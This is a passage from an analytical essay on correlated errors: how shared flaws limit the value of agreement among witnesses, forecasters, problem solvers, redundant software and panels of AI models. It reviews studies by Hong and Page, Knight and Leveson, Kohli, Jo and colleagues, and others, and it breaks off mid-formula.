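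Confidence falls in this example only because witnesses are more likely to pick the suspect in a biased parade (90 percent) than to pick a guilty suspect in a fair one (52 percent). If the figure for a fair parade were 95 percent, more agreement would always strengthen the case. The example also assumes that bias affects either every witness or none, but Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the police might run the parade properly for some witnesses and badly for others. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the general result that a small chance of a shared flaw limits what agreement can prove.

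Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all of them found him guilty. According to the Talmud, this was because the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The calculation by Gunn and colleagues supports the rule, but it treats the judges' votes as independent apart from the shared flaw, although real judges talked to each other.

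In everyday life, people more often make the opposite mistake of counting repeated information as if it were new, which economists call correlation neglect. Suppose four forecasters make separate estimates. Ann reports hers, but each of the others reports the average of Ann's estimate and their own. If Ann's estimate is 40 too high and the others' own estimates are right, the four reports are too high by 40, 20, 20 and 20. Their average is 25 too high, whereas the average of the four original estimates is only 10 too high. You could recover the other three original estimates by doubling each blended report and subtracting Ann's estimate, but only if you knew how the forecasters had made their reports.

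Enke and Zimmermann studied the problem in a 2019 paper, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. In more recent experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, summarised by Sasahara and colleagues, participants received signals whose correlation depended on the truth. Both individuals and small groups had trouble with potentially misleading evidence and often treated correlated signals as independent. The same error is easy to make with AI advice. If two colleagues repeat an answer from one AI model that is right 70 percent of the time, the answer is still 70 percent likely to be right, whereas agreement between two equally accurate, independent advisers would raise that to 84 percent.

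### How often AI advisers should disagree

A person who consults several AI models usually sees the individual answers as well as the majority. Sasahara and colleagues ask how often those answers would conflict if the advisers were independent and equally accurate. They count a panel as split when at least two advisers are on each side, because a lone dissenter may just be one adviser's slip. For K advisers, with K at least 4 and q = 1 − p, the chance of a split is

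1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999 percent of cases, but the panel is split in 61 percent. A user who distrusted the panel whenever it split would distrust it most of the time, even though its majority is almost always right.

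As a panel grows, a correct majority and a split both become almost certain, but at different speeds. Each extra adviser multiplies the chance of no split by roughly p and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly √(4pq). These factors are equal when p² = 4p(1 − p), or p = 0.8. At that accuracy or above, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below it, splits eventually become more likely. They first catch up at 6 advisers if p is 0.6, at 14 if p is 0.7 and at 32 if p is 0.75.

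This crossing is less alarming than it sounds, because a panel can be split and still be right. With 14 advisers at 70 percent accuracy, this happens 89 percent of the time. The size of the split is more useful to a user than the mere fact of disagreement. Before the votes are seen, the majority of that panel has a 94 percent chance of being right. An 8–6 vote lowers the chance to 84 percent, but it is no reason to think that the panel has failed.

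Too little disagreement among advisers can be a worse sign than disagreement, because it may mean they make the same mistakes. Fourteen independent advisers at 70 percent accuracy should split on about 95 percent of questions. Sasahara and colleagues simulated advisers with correlated hidden scores that determined whether each answer was right. The panels split on 82.5 percent of questions when the correlation between scores was 0.2, and on 63 percent when it was 0.5. They call this shortfall the "dissent deficit". Correlation also made unanimous mistakes far more common. All 14 independent advisers would be wrong together on about one question in 20 million, but the simulated panels were unanimously wrong on about one in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2 and one in 66 at 0.5.

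A low split rate can come from differences in question difficulty as well as from dependent errors. If the advisers are right 51 percent of the time on half the questions and 89 percent on the rest, their average accuracy is still 70 percent, but independent advisers would split on only 73 percent of questions. Unequal accuracy can have a similar effect in a small panel, where one weak adviser may often be the only dissenter. The errors are probably dependent if the panel still splits less often than independent advisers would, after allowing for question difficulty and each adviser's accuracy, and the gap is larger than chance would explain.

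A normal split rate doesn't prove independence either. Sasahara and colleagues describe a four-member panel that is unanimously right half the time, unanimously wrong a tenth of the time, and split two against two otherwise. The members' votes are positively correlated, at about 0.37, but they split on 40 percent of questions, compared with 26 percent for independent members of the same accuracy. The test has so far worked only on simulated panels. Real panels could show a large shortfall in splits, given that Kohli's nine AI judges were worth only about two independent ones.

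Many AI systems ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. If the settings stay the same, the answers to each question are independent draws, and the formula for splits holds exactly for yes/no questions. But all the draws share the model's weaknesses. On a question the model gets right 70 percent of the time, the majority of 14 draws is right 94 percent of the time. On one it gets right only 30 percent of the time, the majority is right 6 percent of the time. The draws are equally likely to split in both cases, so the user can't tell from the votes whether the majority is likely to be right.

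## Does diversity beat ability in solving problems?

In a vote, one member who is right loses to nine who are wrong. Searching for a solution is different, because if one engineer out of ten finds a way to make an engine more efficient, the other nine can adopt it, as long as they recognise that it is better. Suppose each engineer has a 20 percent chance of success. If they fail independently, the group succeeds 89 percent of the time. If they all get stuck on the same designs, it succeeds only 20 percent of the time, like a single engineer.

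Page argues in *Making the Difference* that diversity helps problem solvers because they can combine their tools, not because it spreads risk as a portfolio does. The best-known version of the idea comes from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), in which Hong and Page compared a team of the best individual solvers with a team picked at random. The random team did better, and Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability".

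### Solvers on a ring

Hong and Page arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver has a rule made of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) looks one position ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks four ahead from wherever it stands, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. There are 1,320 such rules. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting positions.

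The solvers in a group take turns searching. The first searches until it is stuck, the second continues from there, and after the last solver's turn the first tries again. The search ends when it reaches a position where every solver is stuck.

In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 individually and reached 93.2 as a group, while ten random solvers averaged 85.6 individually and reached 94.7. The group scores over 50 trials were:

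| Group | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The advantage is small but reliable. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* with groups of nine on 1,000 rings, and the random group won on 97.6 percent of them. But ability can't matter much in this model, because only three points separate the best solver from the worst, whereas working in a group adds at least six.

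A ring of six positions is small enough to work through by hand:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 40 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 100 |

Give each solver two different step lengths between 1 and 3. From position 2, the rule (1, 2) moves one step to position 3, worth 90. Positions 4 and 5 are worth less, so the solver stops there and never finds position 6. The six possible rules do as follows:

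| Rule | Gets stuck at | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 96.7 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 96.7 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 93.3 |
| (2, 3) | 5 | 91.7 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 86.7 |
| (3, 2) | 5 | 83.3 |

The two best solvers get stuck in the same place, so as a pair they still average 96.7. The two worst get stuck in different places, and each can move on from where the other stops, so together they reach 100 from every starting position. So do 12 of the 15 possible pairs, and a pair picked at random averages 98.3.

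### What the theorem assumes

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as the logic behind the experiment. Its assumptions, in words, are:

- everyone agrees on how good each solution is, and one solution is the best;
- no solver ever moves to a worse solution, and a solver who tries again from its own stopping point gets no further;
- no solver finds the best solution from every starting point;
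- at every solution except the best, at least one solver can move on;
- one solver has a higher average score than any other;
- a group gets stuck only where all its members are stuck;
- solvers are drawn at random from a fixed list, and the same solver can come up any number of times.

A group that contains every solver on the list always reaches the best solution, because some solver can improve on any lesser solution and none makes it worse. A large enough random draw will contain every solver. The rival group consists of the top performers from a far larger draw. Because repeats are allowed and one solver is the unique best, these will all be copies of that solver. They get stuck in the same places, so the group does no better than that solver alone, which sometimes fails to reach the best solution.

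In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) illustrates this with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. In 10,000 rolls, the best solver will come up far more than fifty times, so the "fifty best" are all copies of that solver. The theorem therefore compares a complete set of solvers with a single one.

That differs greatly from the example Hong and Page use to introduce their paper, in which an organisation can hire either the 20 highest scorers among 1,000 applicants or 20 applicants picked at random. The 20 highest scorers are different people, who may well get stuck in different places. Hong and Page acknowledge that identical copies are an artefact of the simple version of their theorem, and say that in a more general version the best solvers are merely similar. Romaniega replies that the general version has to assume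 this similarity as well. He also shows why it matters that there is only one best solver. If two solvers tie for first place and each can move on where the other is stuck, they may solve the problem from every starting point, and then no random group can beat them.

### The dispute over the mathematics

Thompson, a mathematician, found an error in the theorem as published. Suppose two solutions are equally good, and solvers who reach either one can only move to the other. These solvers satisfy the published condition that somebody can always move on, but they never get closer to the best solution.

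Page replied in a 2015 letter that the counterexample violates a condition in his book *The Difference*, under which some solvers can always improve on any solution except the best. Romaniega objects that the book only requires that no solution except the best be a "local optimum" for every solver. But the 2004 paper defines a local optimum as a solution from which a solver can find nothing better. Page is right about the book on that definition, though the 2004 paper's formal condition was still too weak.

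Daniel Kuehn defended the theorem in 2017 by proposing a rule for breaking ties. He remarked that shoppers still reach the cashier when they are indifferent between one more apple and one more orange. Romaniega points out that a tie-break doesn't help, since it only chooses between two solutions that are both worse than the best one. But the error is easy to repair by requiring that somebody can always find a strictly better solution.

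Thompson's more serious charge is that the repaired theorem is trivial, because it assumes that the whole group succeeds and that the best individual sometimes fails. Landemore and Sakai (2024) respond in a conference draft, *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, that every theorem's premises contain its conclusion, including Condorcet's. This is true, but Condorcet's premises don't include a group that is always right, and it takes some calculation to see how fast a majority's accuracy improves as the group grows. Page had written that the claim about diversity is true "just as 1+1=2 is true". Only the step from the assumptions to the conclusion is that certain, and an employer would still need to check whether the assumptions fit the applicants.

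The theorem also doesn't explain the experiment. It requires that some solver can move higher from every position except the highest. Thompson notes that if the highest position on the ring is out of reach of the second-highest, every solver who arrives at the second-highest is stuck there. With 2,000 positions and steps of up to 20, the chance that the highest is within reach is only about 1 percent. The theorem's condition therefore nearly always fails, and the experiment's evidence has to be judged without the theorem's support.

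### Randomness or coverage

Thompson reproduced the experimental result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. If diversity were the cause, the most diverse groups should do best. But when Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, those groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

In his 2019 reply, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Daniel Singer measured diversity differently. Hong and Page compare two rules place by place, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) count as completely different, although on the small ring they get stuck at the same position. Singer used coverage, the share of the available step lengths that appear in at least one group member's rule. Grim and colleagues report that groups chosen to maximise coverage clearly beat random groups, which would not happen if randomness were the source of the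 advantage.

The two example groups that Thompson printed support Singer. The groups score similarly on Hong and Page's measure, with 120 out of a possible 135 points for the ten best solvers and 131 for the ten random ones. But the best solvers use only 10 of the 20 step lengths, while the random solvers use 19.

### When the better solvers win

Grim and colleagues accept the experimental result but doubt that the "best" solvers in it are experts. Because the values on the ring are random, a rule's success on one ring does not predict its success on the next. On one of their rings, all nine of the best rules contained the steps 4 and 12, but on the next two rings none of the nine best contained either. These solvers were lucky, whereas an expert on fuel efficiency should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's.

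To model problems on which skill carries over, Grim and colleagues smoothed the rings. They gave random values only to some positions and filled in the rest along straight lines between them, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random positions. With steps of up to 12, random groups won below a factor of about 4, and the best solvers won narrowly above it. At a factor of 6, the best solvers scored 0.760 and the random groups 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

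On the smoother rings, the same rules worked best each time, so skill on one ring transferred to others. At a factor of 10, nearly all of the best solvers had a step of 1, which lets them climb a slope without overshooting the top, and a step of 12, which gives them the best chance of jumping across a valley.

The outcome depends on the range of available methods as well as on smoothness. With a smoothing factor of 8, random groups took the lead again once the longest possible step reached 24. Grim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that random groups win when the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor.

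In *Diversity and Democracy* (2018), Holman, Berger and colleagues looked for the best mixture of experts and more varied members in a team. According to Landemore and Sakai's summary, the best relay teams were 80 to 90 percent experts on problems with some regularity. The best share of experts fell to between 30 and 50 percent when all members searched at once from the same point and then continued from the best result. A wrong turn does less harm in this arrangement because the group discards it at the end of the round, whereas in a relay the next solver has to start from it.

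### Ability in the assumptions, and the case for democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2013) used Hong and Page's results to argue that, other things being equal, "more is smarter". On this view, a deliberation open to everyone should produce better results than one restricted to supposedly smarter people. Because nobody can predict which problems a country will face, Landemore considers including everyone the easiest way to get a variety of approaches.

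Romaniega's main objection is that the theorem assumes a great deal of ability, because it requires that no solver ever makes a solution worse. To drop this assumption, he constructs a diverse group whose members approach nearly every problem differently, but where one member makes one particular solution worse. He compares it with a group whose members think much more alike but never make a solution worse. He also lets a group stop in disagreement when one member reverses another's change. The more uniform group always reaches the best solution and the diverse group sometimes doesn't, so ability beats diversity. Romaniega claims no social relevance for this result, which depends on its assumptions as heavily as the original does. But it undermines Landemore's view that one more uninformed voice can only delay a good outcome.

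He also finds a tension in Landemore's position. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large enough random group always agrees on the best solution, but Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely produces unanimity.

Romaniega is mistaken, though, when he states that no group can beat the best solver without including it. In his example with four solutions and three solvers, the best solver averages 12/16, but the other two working together average 13/16. A group of weaker solvers can therefore beat the best one without its help, provided that each of them is competent at something the others aren't.

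Landemore has since moved towards the critics. With Ryota Sakai, she screened 2,662 publications for models like Hong and Page's. In all eight simulation studies that tested very unpredictable problems, diverse groups beat the best solvers, although one study also included a model in which they didn't. On predictable problems, the best solvers usually won when solvers worked in a relay. Landemore and Sakai conclude that ordinary citizens should have the first say where uncertainty is greatest, and experts more power as problems become more predictable. They concede that nobody has formally proved Landemore's extension of the theorem from diversity to numbers.

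The eight studies provide weaker support than eight independent studies would, because most of them use variants of the same ring and several share authors. A flaw in the ring as a model of politics would affect nearly all of them. One such flaw is that solvers on the ring know exactly how good a solution is as soon as they reach it, whereas citizens may still disagree about a policy years after adopting it. The debate continues, with Barrett (2025) arguing in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

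A varied group can beat a group of individually better solvers if the problem is hard, all the members are competent, the better solvers get stuck in the same places, and everyone can recognise an improvement. Models of group problem solving are poor evidence of how often these conditions hold. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated two of these models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

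### When everyone uses one adviser's method

Suppose a common adviser teaches all six solvers on the small ring its own rule, (1, 2), which is one of the two best. Their average individual score rises from 91.4 to 96.7. But a pair working in relay now also averages 96.7, down from 98.3 for a random pair before, and adding more members no longer helps.

Sharing only a starting point is less harmful. If the adviser proposes position 3, where its own search gets stuck, but the solvers keep their original rules, 14 of the 15 possible pairs reach the top. Separate starting points also help when everyone uses the same rule. If two solvers both use the rule (1, 2) and start at independent random positions, the better of their two results averages 98.9.

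The worst case is a group that takes both its starting point and its method from the adviser. Everyone begins at position 3, nobody finds a better position from there, and the group stays at 90 however many people join. Someone who kept a different method could still help the others by finding position 6, but only if the group judged the two solutions for itself. If it asked the adviser which was better, and the adviser ranked its own higher, the group would stay at position 3.

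## How often AI models make the same mistakes, and why

Engineers relied on independent errors long before people took advice from AI models. In N-version programming, different people each write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the programs on each input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, two or more of them fail together about three times in 100 million runs. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg, where any disagreement between the two programs turned the lights red.

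Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

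Six of the students' programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common education at one university doesn't explain them.

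Some of these faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one failed on the same input only eight times. Other students remembered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The same misconception can therefore cause many joint failures or hardly any, depending on the rest of the program.

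Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally rejected independence of errors only for one small program, and had said that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though by less than the theory predicted.

### Some inputs are harder for everyone

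Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why programmers who never meet can write programs that fail together. Let h(x) be the share of all suitable programmers whose program would fail on input x. If you pick two programmers separately at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is h(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

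chance that both fail = (average of h)² + variance of h

If two programs fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same input is the square of the average failure rate. When some inputs are harder than others, the chance is higher by the variance of the failure rate across inputs. Suppose the average program fails on 1 percent of inputs. If every input is equally hard, two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000. If instead 2 percent of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail and the rest cause no failures, the average is still 1 percent, but two programs fail together on 50 inputs in 10,000.

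An input can be hard because the problem is hard, or because all the programmers learned geometry from the same textbook. h(x) is the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. A follow-up paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considers programs written by deliberately different methods and shows that this makes simultaneous failures less likely. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it measures the extent to which inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If each method in the example has trouble with a different 2 percent of inputs, the two programs never fail together, although each fails as often as before.

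### The same wrong answer

Companies that build language models are in much the same position as the students, since they work separately on the same job. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the largest comparison of the models' mistakes, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models, many of them from the Llama 3 generation or earlier. They used two public leaderboards that record how models answer multiple-choice exams. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

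| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 42% | 13% |

The 60 percent applies only to questions that both models missed. If two models miss the same 10 percent of an exam, they give the same wrong answer on about 6 percent of the exam.

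Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because wrong answers are rarely equally tempting. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and three quarters of the people who miss it choose the same one, while the rest split evenly between the other two. Two people who answer separately and both miss the question will then choose the same wrong option 59 percent of the time, about as often as the models on HELM.

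A model can give the same wrong answer almost every time it is asked a question. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without the passages they referred to, 1,200 times each. On three of them it chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. Bradley also compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the exam behind the Hugging Face figures, and found that every pair shared wrong answers more often than guessing would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong by the answer key, but on six of the seven the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such faulty questions are rare in the exam as a whole.

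Kim and colleagues also found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2 points, but agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One HELM pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although neither company had disclosed any connection between the models.

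The link with accuracy also appears in Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracy, which spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each 90 percent accurate on four-option questions should agree on 81.3 percent of them. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is 8.7/18.7, or about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

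Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most tasks of a second test, though one of the alternative measures showed no clear trend. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the rise. As models improve, these account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes, and good models will be marked wrong on the same questions.

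### What a panel of models is worth

Kohli's nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. They came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

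The nine judges were each wrong on 28 to 36 percent of items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 percent. On two similar data sets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

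More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges and, separately, using a standard method that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes. Across four data sets, neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the majority's accuracy and that of independent judges. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 21 percent of the gap on one data set but did worse than a simple majority on another. Rewording the question barely changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

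Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the data set. This corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between models. Kohli simulated the panels of ten people by drawing ten answers at random from the pool of 100 for each item. The comparison also favours people because it counts the most common human answer as correct. The crowd as a whole can therefore never be wrong, and a model that avoids a common human mistake is marked wrong. People's errors on these tasks are probably less correlated than models' errors, but the true difference may be smaller than Kohli's figures suggest.

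Two studies from the second half of 2026 report still higher correlations on other kinds of task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests 15 small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities few people know, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Averaging many answers from one model removed the random part of its error, because the answers' deviations from the model's own average were practically uncorrelated. Each model's typical error on each question remained, and these errors correlated at 0.83 between two models, or about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. If these errors had been independent, pooling 15 models would have cut them by a factor of almost four, but in most comparisons it hardly reduced them. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of this, since removing the doubtful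 5.5 percent of questions changed the models' average error by about 5 percent.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scores how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks. Within a cluster of eight frontier models, the scores had an average correlation of 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for how much models in general deviated on each task. These correlations are based on the size of errors, so they are not comparable with Kohli's 0.39, which is based only on whether answers were right or wrong. All of these studies used models older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026. If the trend that Goel and colleagues found has continued, the newest models' errors are more alike than those of Kohli's judges, but this is an extrapolation.

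### Why models err alike

AI models probably make many of the same mistakes because developers build them in similar ways. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models pick up the same misconceptions and have the same gaps. Most models also use the same basic design, the transformer. Developers then tune them with similar example answers and similar methods for matching people's preferences, and sometimes train one model on another's output. It is hard to say how much each cause contributes, because companies seldom publish the details and researchers can rarely change one factor while keeping the others fixed.

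The type of network seems to matter less than training. Goel and colleagues compared two versions of Falcon3, one a transformer and the other a Mamba model, which is a different type of network. On their similarity scale, the two versions scored 0.06 with each other. The Mamba version scored only 0.01 to 0.02 with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy, which come from other developers.

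A bigger difference appeared after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests by showing it examples. Before this step, the Falcon3 transformer had a similarity of 0.02 to 0.04 with its Llama and Mistral counterparts. For the tuned versions, the similarity was 0.16 to 0.17. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their models on similar examples. Similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among tuned models than among untuned ones.

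Whether two models come from the same company does little to predict how much their errors overlap. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation between two models from the same family was only about 0.05 higher than between two from different families. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family cut the panel from nine judges to seven. The seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, a lower figure than for the original panel, because the best judges tended to miss the same items.

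*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment on a cause of correlated errors. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely. Begin and colleagues compared released versions of the same models from before and after this step. They asked each version the same questions about popular misconceptions several times and measured the correlation between the errors of separate runs. For Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation rose after preference training from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A later stage of training, which rewards answers that a computer can verify, added only 0.03.

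This is good evidence that preference training makes a model more consistent with itself. But the paper's title goes further, and the before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether different models become more like each other. Training could make each model repeat its own mistakes more consistently, even if those mistakes differ between models. Begin and colleagues measured the correlation between different models only after training. It averaged 0.40 among four families of small models, compared with 0.68 between runs of the same model. By the formula for the effective number of judges, ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models with a correlation of 0.40 would be worth about 2.2.

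The correlation between runs also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation for one Llama model from 0.85 to 0.54 and reduced accuracy by about two points. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Both changes are cheaper than buying access to a second company's model, but they don't give the copies any knowledge the original lacks.

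### The dispute over question difficulty

Kim and colleagues compared models with random guessers, and Goel and colleagues compared them with independent models of the same accuracy. Neither baseline accounts for differences in question difficulty, which according to Eckhardt and Lee are enough to make separate programs fail together. Jo, Garg and Raghavan therefore reanalysed the same two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). Garg also co-authored the study by Kim and colleagues.

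Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability score and each question two numbers, d for how easy it is and a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(a × ability + d), where Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They estimated these numbers from the models' answers, subtracted the predicted chance of success from each actual result, and correlated the remainders across models. The models' errors looked strongly correlated when all questions were assumed to be equally hard. Letting difficulty vary shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

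Taken alone, this result suggests that earlier studies had mostly measured the difficulty of exams. But Jo and colleagues also show why the method can miss real similarity. Suppose three models are copies of one another, so they all get the same 70 questions right and the same 30 wrong. To an analyst who doesn't know this and works out difficulty from their answers, 70 questions look very easy and 30 look impossible. Difficulty then accounts for every shared mistake, and the copies appear to be independent. The similarity becomes visible only when a different model gets some of the 30 questions right, which shows that those questions were hard for the copies but not for every model.

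The same thing happened with real models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the leftover correlations looked like noise. As they added models from other companies, OpenAI's models began to look alike. They repeated the test with 57 simpler programs that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests seemed unrelated until the researchers added programs of other types to the comparison.

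Making the baseline more detailed doesn't solve the problem. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement while treating the models as independent. In the extreme case, the analyst puts every question into a category defined by which models get it right. They therefore advise researchers to decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, which kinds of agreement shouldn't count as evidence of dependence, to include varied models, and to report results under several reasonable baselines.

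Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM leaderboard data can't settle whether its models share flaws. The models' errors may be nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or the models may be too similar for the method to tell. The Hugging Face leaderboard results are clearer because its models fall into two groups that match who made them and how, rather than what subjects they are good at. Jo and colleagues accept this as evidence of some shared flaws.

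Kohli also allowed for difficulty and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the 100 people had disagreed about them, then simulated judges who voted independently within each group. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the real panel and independent judges. With ten groups, they explained 13.5 percent, and on the other data sets up to about a third. In a second test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between judges. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

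The two studies use different exams and models, but a likelier reason for their disagreement is that they measure difficulty differently. Kohli measured it from people's answers, and Jo and colleagues from the models' own. If nearly every model gets a question wrong that people find easy, the models share a flaw by Kohli's method, but the question is hard by the other.

Kohli's data contain mistakes of this sort, because the judges answered "contradiction" too often. On the items that all nine got wrong, about half of the errors were answers of "contradiction" where people had seen none, although that was the right answer to only 16.5 percent of all items. Difficulty for humans explains some of the correlation, since 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong came from the third on which people disagreed most. But it leaves most of the correlation unexplained. Even on the 179 items where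 at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges.

Goel and colleagues measured difficulty from models' answers and still found that it mattered little. When they sorted questions by how many models answered correctly, models' mistakes were about equally similar at every level, though slightly more similar on the hardest questions. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. But we can't tell from this how much similarity would remain if each question had its own difficulty, as in the analysis by Jo and colleagues. A direct test would apply the human and model-based measures of difficulty to the same answers.

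The best way to measure a question's difficulty depends on what a company wants to know. If it wants to know whether human reviewers would catch what its models miss, it should judge difficulty by how well people answer, because questions that are hard only for models are the ones where reviewers can help. If it wants to know whether two models are more alike than other models on the market, it can judge difficulty by how well models answer, provided its sample of models is varied enough.

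### When the raw joint failure rate is enough

For many purposes the reason for a shared mistake is irrelevant. If two models both overlook a tumour, the patient is no better off because the scan was hard to read. What counts is the raw rate of joint failure, and no baseline is necessary to measure it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that links this rate to accuracy and correlation. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

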